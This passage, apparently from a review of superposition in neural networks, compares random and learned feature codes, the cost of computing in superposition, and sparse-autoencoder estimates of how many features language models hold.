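If the code stays random, unequal frequencies reduce the number of features by a factor of six, because the rarest features need a lower rate of false detections and the noise is unchanged. The number instead rises more than fivefold if the code adapts to the frequencies. In the adapted code, about 720 features account for more than half of all activity and do not interfere with any others. The 1/$i$ law is only an illustration, but any strongly unequal frequencies would have both effects. If training finds such a code, the random-code bound is too low for the network as a whole.

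### Ignored, shared or dedicated

Elhage and colleagues tested what training does with features of unequal importance in the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and both features' activation probability from 1 to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

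The resulting "phase diagram" has three regions, in which the model uses its single dimension for the first feature alone, for the second alone, or for both in opposite directions. The third region appears only if the features are sparse. The transitions are sharp because each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best solution switches from one arrangement to another where their curves cross.

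For binary features and no bias, the boundaries take one line to derive. If the second feature has importance $I$, dropping the less important one costs $p\min(1,I)$. Sharing fails only when both are active, which costs $(1+I)p^2$. Sharing is therefore better if

$$p<\frac{\min(1,I)}{1+I}.$$

Two features should share only when $p<1/2$ if they are equally important, and only when $p<1/11$ if one is ten times as important as the other.

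With three features in two dimensions, the model can also give the third feature its own dimension, if it is important enough, and represent the other two as an opposite pair in the remaining dimension. Frequency has a similar effect. Elhage and colleagues took five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, each active on 5% of inputs, and changed the frequency of one. The other four moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the model dropped it and arranged the rest as two opposite pairs.

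Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain these outcomes as the optimal division of a limited budget of dimensions. They define the capacity $C_i$ of a feature by the same formula as the dimensionality of Elhage and colleagues, so each $C_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and the total is at most $d$. If more capacity never hurts, the optimum uses all $d$ dimensions and equalizes the marginal benefit of capacity among features that share dimensions. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below this common level even at $C_i = 0$, and a full dimension if its marginal benefit is still above that level at $C_i = 1$.

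To work this out, they use a network that has to compute the single number $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$ with fewer squaring units than there are terms. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $v_i$ measures importance. Their fourth moment $\kappa=\mathbb E[x_i^4]$, the kurtosis, is the same for all features. With the best bias, the expected loss is

$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i\big(\|w_i\|^2-v_i\big)^2+2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 .$$

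The first term penalizes features that the network represents too weakly or too strongly, and the second penalizes overlaps. A larger kurtosis makes the first term more important, so the network accepts more overlap in order to represent more features. The optimal capacity is

$$C_i=\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda}-\frac{2}{\kappa-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\lambda$ is a price that makes the capacities add up to $d$. A feature gets its own dimension if $v_i>\lambda$, and nothing if $v_i<2\lambda/(\kappa-1)$. Features in between share.

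This formula holds for $\kappa>3$. When $\kappa$ is 3 (the kurtosis of a Gaussian) or less, the benefit of extra capacity doesn't diminish, so sharing brings no advantage and the network can store just the $d$ most important features. Kurtosis grows as a feature becomes rarer. A feature that is uniform between $-a$ and $a$ with probability $p$, and zero otherwise, has kurtosis $1.8/p$, so sharing helps only when $p<0.6$. At $p=0.01$ the kurtosis is 180, and features whose importance differs by a factor of up to about 90 can share dimensions. With ten features per dimension, a feature has to be about nine times as important as the others to get its own dimension, and the network drops one that is only a tenth as important as the others.

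Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern when they trained versions of their model with ReLU and GeLU units (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). However, with six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues sometimes keeps a feature in superposition even if that feature is orders of magnitude more important than any other, so training does not always produce dedicated dimensions. It is also uncertain how far the threshold of 3 applies to storage, since the quadratic model only has to compute a sum, not return the individual features.

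### What changes when features occur together

Correlation between features affects the capacity of even a random code, because it makes the number of active features vary between inputs. In 4,096 dimensions, if half of the inputs have 50 active features and half have 150, the average is 100, but the false detection rate is 3.3 times as high as when every input has exactly 100. The inputs with 150 active features produce nearly all the errors. If ten false detections are allowed per input, the limit drops from 14,600 features to about 4,400.

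A learned code can do better by arranging its directions to suit the features that occur together. The gap between the average readouts of feature $i$ when it is active and when it is absent is, for binary features,

$$1+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,\big[P(j\mid i)-P(j\mid \text{not } i)\big],$$

where $P(j\mid i)$ is the probability that feature $j$ is active given that $i$ is. For independent features the bracket is zero and the gap is 1. If $j$ tends to accompany $i$, a positive overlap widens the gap.

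Suppose that *Christmas* has an overlap of 0.1 with each of ten related features. Typically, five of them are active on an input that mentions Christmas and almost none on other inputs. The average readout is then 1.5 with *Christmas* and close to 0 without it. But a text about winter could activate the same five features without mentioning Christmas, and the readout would be 0.5, which is the old cut-off. Moving the cut-off to 0.75 separates all the cases, but with a margin of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Positive overlap therefore makes it easier to distinguish topics but harder to distinguish features within a topic.

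In small models, Elhage and colleagues observed that features that occur together tend to become orthogonal when there is enough room. With less room, their directions lie close together, and with even less, they merge into one. In a larger model with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal even though the model as a whole was in superposition. This reduces interference below the random level because features in the same set are the ones that inputs activate together.

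Features that rarely or never occur together can share dimensions with less interference. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which rarely appear in the same text, and call the resulting overlap incidental. The models of Elhage and colleagues tend to give such features negative overlaps. If two features never occur together, they can point in opposite directions along one dimension, and a ReLU can recover both without error, however frequent they are.

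Larger exclusive groups can fit even more features per dimension. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle can represent the days of the week in a plane. If exactly one day is active, its readout is 1 and the next highest is 0.62, so any cut-off between these values identifies the day. This gives 3.5 features per dimension without errors, even though these features would be far too frequent to share a plane if they were independent. However, the margin against noise from elsewhere is again narrower.

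### Overlap that helps reconstruction

Prieto and colleagues studied correlated features using real text, with each word as a known feature. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common ones like prepositions. Each sample recorded only which of these words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on about 1.6 million samples.

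Their explanation starts from a model without a ReLU, which does best by projecting the data onto its $d$ strongest directions of variation. If the feature values, measured from their averages, vary in only $d$ dimensions, this projection reconstructs them perfectly, so

$$\|w_i\|^2x_i+\text{interference}=x_i .$$

The interference on a feature is then exactly $(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,x_i$. For a column with a squared length of 0.3, related features supply the other 70% of the value. Such a solution also needs smaller weights, because its squared column lengths add up to $d$, while a code of unit-length directions that filters out interference needs a total of $n$. Weight decay should therefore favour constructive overlap. In the trained models, related words formed clear clusters in 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker in 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay.

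The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because texts that mention January mention December and February more often than they mention August. No two month directions were orthogonal, yet a linear readout explained 98% of their variance. *December* also contributed to the reconstruction of *Christmas*. When all twelve months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled, so a list of months didn't falsely activate *Christmas*.

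The word *Beatles* shows the benefit most directly. The model barely reconstructed it when it was the only active word. On real text, the readouts of *Beatles* and the band members' surnames explained more than half of the variance. The model reconstructed *Beatles* better in context than alone in 81% of the samples that contained it. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false detections in similar texts that didn't mention the band.

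In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted the words that each type of readout could recover, with a threshold of half the variance. A linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed the ReLU, for a total of 5.7 words per dimension. The remaining 5,405 words fell into neither group, apparently because the model recovered too little of their variance.

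The linear results alone don't prove that correlation raises capacity. In this model, the fractions of variance that a linear readout explains can add up to 800 for independent features, and 522 words with half their variance explained add up to only 261. The comparison between *Beatles* in context and *Beatles* alone is better evidence. But a readout that relies on *Lennon* and *McCartney* is partly guessing the word rather than retrieving it, so it is unclear how to count the word. In the extreme case where two features always occur together, one direction represents both, and counting them as two stored features exaggerates the capacity.

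A circle can also appear without any correlation in the inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to output the relative position of pairs drawn from 1,000 US cities, with no pair repeated. A linear readout of its city vectors recovered the coordinates of cities not used to fit it, explaining 98% of the variance. The network mostly uses two features, the coordinates, although one could count 1,000 city features. Keeping only those two gave 93% accuracy, compared with 98% for the full vectors.

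### Arrangements that repeat between training runs

If directions were random draws, different pairs of features would overlap in two networks trained from different starting weights. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether correlations prevent this. They trained networks with fewer dimensions than groups to find which of several groups of numbers has the largest sum. In their illustrated example, seven groups share two dimensions.

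They trained networks on three kinds of data and, for each kind, compared the overlap matrices of 45 pairs of training runs. With independent inputs, the arrangement of features varied widely between runs. When inputs came in pairs that were active together, the two inputs in each pair became orthogonal, but the rest of the arrangement still varied. When the inputs formed a cycle of groups and neighbouring groups tended to be active together, all runs placed the groups in nearly the same cyclic order. The differences in similarity between runs across the three kinds of data were statistically significant.

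An adversarial attack is a small change to an input that makes a network misclassify it, and the best change depends on the overlaps between feature directions. Two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have the same overlaps and the same best attacks, so the success rate of attacks designed for one network and used on another indirectly measures how similar their arrangements of directions are. These attacks worked in 5% of cases with independent inputs, 33% with paired inputs and 98% with cyclic inputs.

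Stevinson and colleagues found similar agreement in image classifiers. They trained five vision transformers on each of several image collections, forced the last layer through a narrow bottleneck, and treated the vector that scores each class as that class's direction. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the overlap matrices of different runs was 0.99 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.80 with a ten-dimensional one. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it was between 0.89 and 0.92 at every width. Classes that look alike overlap more. For example, *cat* is closer to *dog* than to unrelated classes.

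The average size of these overlaps does not reveal this structure. For CIFAR-100, the mean absolute overlap was 0.16 in 20 dimensions and 0.08 in 50. An evenly spread code with roughly Gaussian overlaps would have almost the same values, and a random code would have 0.18 and 0.11. A network can therefore match the average overlap of an ideal code even though which classes overlap depends on the data. Which pairs overlap matters most for errors, since a cat is more likely than a truck to resemble a dog.

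Runs on independent data would assign features to different directions even if the arrangement were perfectly regular, because exchanging the directions of unrelated features doesn't change the loss. The disagreement between runs therefore doesn't show that those codes were random.

### Overlap, co-activation and strength

The natural next step is to weight the overlaps in a language model by how the model uses them. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, do this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct each activation vector from a few entries of their dictionary, called latents. For two latents with unit directions, they define the effective interference as

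$$(w_i\cdot w_j)\;\pi_{ij}\;M_{ij},$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability that both are active and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. A large overlap counts for nothing if the two latents never occur together.

On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, they trained four types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, about 40 of them active at once. In the most constrained version, the encoder had no bias and had to use the same unit-length directions as the dictionary. During training, the total squared overlap across the dictionary rose, while the squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Training moved apart latents that were active together and let the others overlap more. Measuring only the overlaps would therefore have wrongly suggested that interference was getting worse.

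When the encoder's directions could differ from the dictionary's, latents that were often active together tended to have positively overlapping dictionary directions. Each latent's encoder probe still responded little to the other latents' dictionary directions, so the probes avoided most of the interference a matched filter would have picked up.

In these SAEs, positive and negative interactions together amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, and the positive ones exceeded the negative ones by 15–25%. The total is hard to compare with a random code's, which depends on the latents' relative strengths. Forty equally strong latents with random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would produce about 110%, but the figure would be much lower if a few latents dominated. The surplus of positive interactions is clearer evidence of structure, because positive and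 negative interactions should nearly cancel in a random code.

These measurements describe latents, which may not match the model's own features. Costa and Tolooshams warn that splitting one concept into several latents changes the numbers, and that positive interference doesn't necessarily improve reconstruction. Their measure also leaves out the error that limits the random-code count. If *cat* is active and *dog* is absent, the pair adds nothing to the effective interference, but the overlap still raises the matched-filter readout of *dog* and can cause a false detection. Low effective interference therefore doesn't guarantee that a threshold readout can detect every feature correctly.

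### Features that fare worse than in a random code

A random code stores every feature with the same noise, but a trained network may give the rarest or least important features no direction at all. With the kurtosis of 180 from the earlier example, a feature with a tenth of the usual importance is not represented. Rare features that do get a direction may be crowded together, like those in the toy models of Liu and colleagues, where some overlaps were near 1.

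Features that depend on context can be read on typical inputs but not on unusual ones. When an input mentions the Beatles without the usual related words, the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues has almost no information from which to reconstruct it. In a random code, the same input would be one of the easiest to decode, because fewer active features produce less noise.

Closely related features probably lose the most precision. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, a random code falsely detects an absent feature on 0.07% of inputs. If the absent feature has an overlap of 0.3 with an active related feature, noise of only 0.2 is enough to reach the cut-off at 1/2, and the rate rises to 10%. Even if dedicated dimensions for common features halved the noise power, the rate would still be about 3.5%. So a network could represent several times as many features as the random-code bound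 allows and still confuse *cat* with *dog* more often than a random code would.

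## Storing features and computing with them

The capacity bounds take the feature values as given and limit how many features one vector can hold. In a network, some layer has to compute each value and write it into the vector, and a later layer has to read and use it. These steps require weights, and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has only 16.8 million. With 20 active features, the random-code calculation allowed 4.8 trillion features in 4,096 dimensions, or nearly 300,000 per weight, which is too many for such a layer to treat individually.

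Computing also requires more accurate readings than detection does. One ReLU neuron can compute the logical AND of two binary features,

$$x_1\wedge x_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),$$

if it gets the exact values. Suppose that, because of interference, two active features both read 0.55. The neuron then outputs 0.10. For an active feature that reads 0.9 and an absent one that reads 0.45, it outputs 0.35. A cut-off at 1/2 gets all four readings right, but the neuron responds more strongly when the AND is false.

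Adding another layer can't always fix this. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues prove that a linear probe can separate each of two features perfectly even when no layer of ReLU neurons makes their AND linearly separable. They therefore count a feature as represented only if a linear probe reads it to within a small error $\varepsilon$ on every permitted input.

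### Many ANDs from few neurons

Hänni and colleagues study a task they call universal AND. The input is a list of $n$ binary features, at most $k$ of them active, and the network must make the AND of every pair readable. With one neuron per AND, 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

Their construction needs far fewer because it chooses the connections at random. Each neuron takes input from each feature with probability $p$, always with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it responds whenever at least two of its input features are active. To read the AND of *cat* and *dog*, one averages all the neurons that take input from both. If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only *cat* is active, one of these neurons responds only if it also takes input from another active feature, which is rare when $p$ is small.

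For example, with 4,096 neurons, 1,000 features, $p=1/8$ and three active features, about 64 neurons take input from both features in any given pair. When only one feature in a pair is active, the readout for their AND averages 1/4 and exceeds a cut-off of 1/2 about once in 10,000 cases. Each input has about 3,000 such pairs, so it produces about 0.3 false detections on average among all 499,500 ANDs. Those ANDs amount to 122 readable ANDs per neuron. But with ten active features, the readout for a pair with one active member would average 1.1, so the same cut-off would be useless.

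Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $k$, the width has to grow only with the eighth power of $\log n$. Shi and colleagues point out that $(\log_2 n)^8$ is about 25 billion for a million features. The theorem therefore describes how the width grows but doesn't give a realistic number of neurons.

So far every feature has had its own input line. In a hidden layer the features overlap, so each neuron has to read its input features from the stored vector. Hänni and colleagues do this by multiplying a matched filter into the neuron's weights, which adds interference. Up to logarithmic factors, their paper gives the required width as $n^{2/3}$ in the abstract and $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$ in the theorem for one layer.

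A rough signal-to-noise calculation gives the figure in the abstract. A neuron reads $pn$ features, each with interference of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. If the signs are random, the total interference is about $\sqrt{pnk/d}$. The proof uses a $p$ of about $1/\sqrt d$, so the total stays below the neuron's signal of 1 when $n$ is less than about $d^{3/2}/k$.

### Keeping errors from growing

When a neuron adds two readings, their errors add too, so in the worst case the error doubles at every layer and grows from 0.01 to 0.64 after six layers. A VSA would clean up intermediate results by finding the closest entry in the item memory, but a layer with $d$ neurons can't make $n$ comparisons.

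Hänni and colleagues instead place a correction layer after each layer of ANDs. It rounds the neurons' values to remove small deviations and returns a vector with the same active features and less interference. By alternating the two kinds of layer, a network can run a circuit of $n$ logic gates per step for a very large number of steps. The network needs two layers per step and a width of about $n^{2/3}k^2$, and it may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is still a sketch.

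The width grows quickly with $k$. Solving the formula for $n$ gives $d^{3/2}/k^3$, which in 4,096 dimensions is about 33,000 features for $k=2$ but only 4,096 for $k=4$, no more than the number of dimensions. (This sets the unknown constant and the logarithms to 1.)

### The weights needed to specify a function

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how many features a network can compute when its designer doesn't choose them. In their main task, the network computes the AND of each of $n'$ specified pairs of inputs and outputs the results in a specified order. A single architecture must handle every ordered list of pairs, with only the weights changing between lists. They also study a simpler task in which the network only reorders its input features.

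The limit comes from counting. There are $n'!$ ways to order $n'$ outputs, and each requires different weights. The weights must therefore contain at least

$$\log_2(n'!)\approx n'\log_2\frac{n'}{e}$$

bits. A fixed number of $d\times d$ matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight contains a number of bits proportional to $d^2$. The network therefore needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{n'\log n'}$ neurons, and $d$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ features.

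For $d=4096$, $d^2/\log_2 d$ is 1.4 million, or 341 features per dimension. The constant factor is unknown for a real network because it depends on the number of layers, the useful precision of the weights and how much error is tolerable. For example, with one matrix of 8-bit weights and no errors, the count gives a ceiling of about 6.3 million features.

The limit still holds if the network is allowed some errors. Adler and Shavit pick a large set of functions that differ from one another on many inputs, so the intended function can be identified even when some of the network's outputs are wrong. They test the network on one input for each pair on the list, and it may fail on any fixed fraction of these below one half. If they instead counted every pair of active inputs equally, a network that always outputs zero would nearly always be right when the list contains only a small fraction of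 all pairs.

If the network may return the ANDs in any order, the guaranteed minimum with errors falls to a number of bits proportional to $n'$, which raises the ceiling to order $d^2$. If the task is always to compute all pairs, there is only one possible set, so the weights don't have to specify it, and the universal AND construction can exceed the ceiling without contradicting it. The probes that read the ANDs select particular ones instead. Each probe has $d$ weights of its own, and the next layer has only one probe per neuron.

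### A construction close to the ceiling

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that need only about $\sqrt{n'}\log n'$ neurons. Each feature has a code of zeros and ones that marks a random set of about $\log n'$ neurons, and the stored vector is the sum of these codes. The network reads a feature back by averaging over that feature's neurons, which is again a matched filter.

A single $d\times d$ matrix reads all $n$ features, reorders them and writes them back. Each neuron picks up noise of order $n(\log n)^2/d^2$ because the readings are imperfect. If $d$ is large enough compared with $\sqrt n\log n$, the noise is below 1/4. Two ReLU steps then set values below 1/4 to exactly 0 and values above 3/4 to 1. No error remains, so any number of these blocks can follow one another.

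Each AND output is assigned a random set of neurons. Both of its inputs write to these neurons, and a bias of −1 keeps the neurons inactive unless both inputs are active. An input that takes part in very many ANDs would write to too many neurons this way, so Adler and Shavit give such inputs reusable random codes, as in universal AND.

The results for 4,096 dimensions differ enormously:

| | Active features | Formula | Number of features |
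| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored in a random code | 2 | $e^{d/(8k)}$ | about 10¹¹¹ |
| Inputs to universal AND, one layer | fixed | $d^{3/2}$ or $d^2$ | 262,000 or 16.8 million |
| Features per step of a deep circuit | 2 | $d^{3/2}/k^3$ | 33,000 |
| Chosen ANDs, construction | 2 | $\sqrt{n'}\log_2 n'=d$ | 66,000 |
| Chosen ANDs, ceiling | 2 | $d^2/\log_2 d$ | 1.4 million |

(All rows except the first set unknown constants to 1. The second and third also leave out logarithmic factors, and the second leaves out $\varepsilon$.)

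The constructions become much less efficient as more features are active. With $k$ active features, the width of Adler and Shavit's construction grows by a factor of order $k2^k\log n$, and $k2^k$ alone is about 21 million when $k = 20$. The ceiling still applies, because a network that works with 20 active features must also work with two. But neither construction shows that a network could come close to the ceiling with the 20 to 100 active features of the earlier examples.

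### Random codes as a proof tool

Both constructions use random codes for the same reason VSA designers do: a random draw makes nearly all overlaps small without any search. The signal-to-noise calculation then proves that suitable weights exist. Adler and Shavit suggest testing the finished network on every pair of inputs and drawing again if it fails. Some network can achieve the resulting numbers, but training might find better weights or fail to find any as good.

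Random weights can make ANDs readable even in a layer that wasn't designed to compute them. Hänni and colleagues prove this for a layer with Gaussian weights and no bias. To read the AND of two features, they add the outputs of neurons where the two features have weights of the same sign and subtract the outputs of the others. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only these two features are active, neurons in the first group output 0.80 on average and those in the second 0.33. If only one of the two is active, both groups average 0.40, so the average difference is zero.

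A successful probe for an AND is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to compute it, or that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain why researchers can read arbitrary logical combinations of concepts from language models. They also advise caution in judging how many of the features found by sparse autoencoders a model uses.

The ceiling is also hard to apply to a trained network because the network computes one function, not every function in a family. Its features may follow a rule that takes few bits to specify, like the binding rule in Zhang and McCoy's networks. If skip connections carry features forward unchanged, the features in one vector can also come from the weights of many layers. For arbitrary, unrelated features, though, the number of weights should be a much better guide than the exponential storage bound.

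### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

Researchers disagree about whether small networks learn to compute more functions than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues reported an early example, a network that outputs the absolute value of each sparse feature. Computing each absolute value in a separate circuit would require two ReLU neurons per feature, but the trained network shared its neurons among features. Some neurons cancelled the unwanted effects of others.

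The dispute is about a model that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 50 ReLU neurons and must output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. A network that computes 50 of the features perfectly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed all 100 functions with its 50 neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original model places the 100 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a skip connection adds the input to the output. The random directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1000}=0.03$, so the skip connection adds interference to every output. Bhagat and colleagues show that training this model is equivalent to training a plain layer on the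 target

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains these overlaps. The network could therefore lower its loss by cancelling the crosstalk of a random code, without computing any additional ReLU functions.

Their experiments support this. Without $M$, the network was no better than one that ignores half the features. The loss fell as they increased the size of the random entries in $M$ up to about 0.03. A network trained with $M$ lost its advantage as soon as they removed $M$ and continued training. Weights derived from $M$ alone also beat the simple baseline, but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars, but the failure without $M$ is strong evidence against the original interpretation.

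Heimersheim, who worked on both of these studies, then found with Ferreira da Silva a version that probably does compute in superposition (*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, 2026). They removed the skip connection, which removes $M$, and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones. For example, errors of 0.75 on two features have a larger sum of squares than an error of 1 on one feature (1.13 against 1), but a smaller sum of fourth powers (0.63 against 1).

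With squared error, the network still learned half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them. Every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had a similar effect.

They could also explain how the network works. Each feature activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. When they moved the activations of one feature to the neurons of another, the strongest output was always the second feature. The solution resembles the sparse random codes of Hänni and colleagues, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested how much the learned sets matter by replacing them with designed ones and fitting only three numbers:

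| Sets of neurons | Loss relative to the trained network | Typical error relative to the trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Random, with reduced overlaps | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| Equal load on every neuron | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| Equal load, with reduced overlaps | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Learned sets, same three numbers | 1.13 | 1.03 |

(The last column is the fourth root of the loss.)

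A random code is therefore a good approximation here, with errors only about 17% larger than in the trained network. Most of the difference arises because the trained network avoids large overlaps and spreads the load evenly. But the setting is favourable, with one layer, two features per neuron and two active features on average. The result also depends on an unusual loss function, whereas squared error was enough to produce superposition in the storage models.

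Borobia and colleagues found the same effect of the loss in 400 small networks with up to 400 dimensions. After training with the fourth-power loss, the lowest possible average interference was almost exactly that of an evenly spread code, but after training with squared error it was 19 to 32 times as high. They also measured how many active features a linear probe with a cut-off could handle in the worst case. On this measure, networks trained with the fourth-power loss had a 42% advantage over an untrained code at the smallest width, but only 18% at the largest.

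In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a small network trained on universal AND learned dense circuits, in which neurons take input from many features, instead of the sparse circuits in the proof. The network had too few neurons but enough weights, so it didn't come close to Adler and Shavit's limits.

For language models, the evidence is indirect. If a model corrects small errors in each feature separately, a disturbance spread over many features should affect it less than an equally long one along a single feature. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests this by splitting disturbances into components along candidate feature directions, raising the components to a power and adding them up. A power of 2 would mean that only the disturbance's length matters. The power that best predicted the model's response was above 2 for three kinds of directions, including those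 from sparse autoencoders, and for one kind this held in six language models. The correction layers of Hänni and colleagues should produce this result, but a network that computes fewer functions than it has neurons could also benefit from suppressing noise.

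## Estimates of how many features language models have

Estimates of how many features a language model has come either from a geometric calculation of how many nearly orthogonal directions fit into its activation space, or from the size of the dictionaries researchers train with sparse autoencoders.

### Packing nearly orthogonal directions

Popular accounts of superposition often say that a large model has room for billions of concepts. The usual argument picks a largest permitted overlap $\mu$ and asks how many random directions satisfy it. The formula for the largest overlap among $n$ random directions, $\mu=\sqrt{4\ln n/d}$, then gives

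$$n=e^{d\mu^2/4}.$$

In 12,288 dimensions, the width of GPT-3, limiting the overlap between directions to 0.1 allows about 20 trillion directions, and limiting it to 0.05 allows about 2,200. The second number is smaller than the number of coordinate axes, 12,288, which don't overlap at all.

The result depends almost entirely on $\mu$, and the argument does not determine which value to use. A million directions require $\mu=0.067$ (an angle of 86.2°), a billion require 0.082 (85.3°) and a trillion require 0.095 (84.6°). Reducing the required angle by less than one degree therefore multiplies the number of directions by a thousand.

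The formula also applies only to random directions, and a careful arrangement can fit far more. Three 4,096-dimensional Kerdock codes, placed in mutually orthogonal blocks, fill 12,288 dimensions and together contain 25 million directions with no overlap above 1/64. Since 1/64 is below 0.05, at least 25 million directions fit at $\mu=0.05$, rather than 2,200.

A bigger problem is that the argument only considers pairs of directions, while an activation vector is a sum of many. If five active features each overlap the same absent feature by 0.1, they raise its readout to a cut-off of 1/2.

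In the random-code calculation for typical sets of active features, the number of false detections depends strongly on the number of active features, $k$. With 20 trillion features in 12,288 dimensions and a cut-off at 1/2, there are about 330,000 false detections per input when $k = 100$ and 15 billion when $k = 300$. If false detections may number at most a tenth of the active features, the vector supports about 670 million features when $k = 100$ and 44,000 when $k = 300$. The packing formula gives 20 trillion in both cases because it doesn't depend on $k$.

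Limited precision would not rule out the larger number, 20 trillion features. Shi and colleagues note that if each component has a fixed number of distinguishable values, the number of distinguishable vectors is at most that number to the power $d$. With 16 values per component, 12,288 components can hold about 49,000 bits, and specifying which 100 of the 20 trillion features are active takes only 3,900. The vector could therefore contain this information, although a threshold readout couldn't extract it.

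The theorem of Garg and colleagues allows exponentially many readable features, but with an error tolerance of 1/2, their construction guarantees a billion features in 12,288 dimensions only if at most six are active at once.

The packing number isn't an upper limit for a trained network either. Related features can overlap by much more than 0.1, as the months did in Prieto and colleagues' word autoencoder, and a network with such overlaps can have more directions than the formula gives.

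### Dictionaries with millions of latents

Sparse autoencoders provide an estimate based on real activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, using the vector that passes from layer to layer halfway through the model:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latents | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 | 33,554,432 |
| Unused | 2% | 35% | 65% |
| In use | 1.0 million | 2.7 million | 12 million |

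All three sparse autoencoders had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. A latent was counted as unused if it stayed inactive on a sample of ten million tokens, so a latent for something rarer could be counted as unused.

OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 in the same year. Neither company has published the width of its model, so the ratio of latents to dimensions is not publicly known for either SAE.

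Templeton and colleagues also tested how complete their dictionaries were. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. They then had Claude describe those latents and asked a person whether any description singled out the concept named in the phrase. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

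"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the text. The chance of a concept having a latent reached one half at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use.

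Turning this rule into a total requires deciding how rare a concept may be. It also requires assuming that every concept has its own feature, which the borough test doesn't establish. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for New York State. The missing boroughs might also be combinations of features, in which case a larger dictionary could give each one a latent without finding any new features. Templeton and colleagues still think they are probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, but they have no estimate of the total. They expect finding every feature in every layer to take more computation than training the model did.

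For models with open weights, the width is known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and with 131,072 latents on Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096. They chose a ratio of 32 latents per dimension for both. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study of the method, also sets the dictionary size to the model's dimension times a number the researcher picks.

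Researchers also choose L0. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same activations with five L0 values between 80 and 320. The ratio of latents to dimensions is therefore a design decision unless the latents are shown to correspond to features.

### Too many latents or too few

Some known faults of SAEs make the dictionary larger than the set of features, and others make it smaller. They also affect L0, which one would like to use as an estimate of $k$:

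| | Latents compared with features | L0 compared with $k$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting one feature into several latents | Too many | Can be too high |
| Covering a curved structure with many latents | Too many | Can be too high |
| Merging correlated features (hedging) | Too few | Too low |
| Absorbing a general feature into a specific latent | Little change | Too low |
| No latent for a rare feature | Too few | Slightly too low |
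| False activations | Little change | Too high |

Latents split as the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet get larger. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the medium one has two and the largest has eleven, all more specific than the original and close to it in direction. The model did not change, so at least some of the growth in latents comes from finer description. Other latents in the larger dictionaries are new, such as a group for earthquakes that Templeton and colleagues found in the two larger dictionaries, with no counterpart in the smallest.

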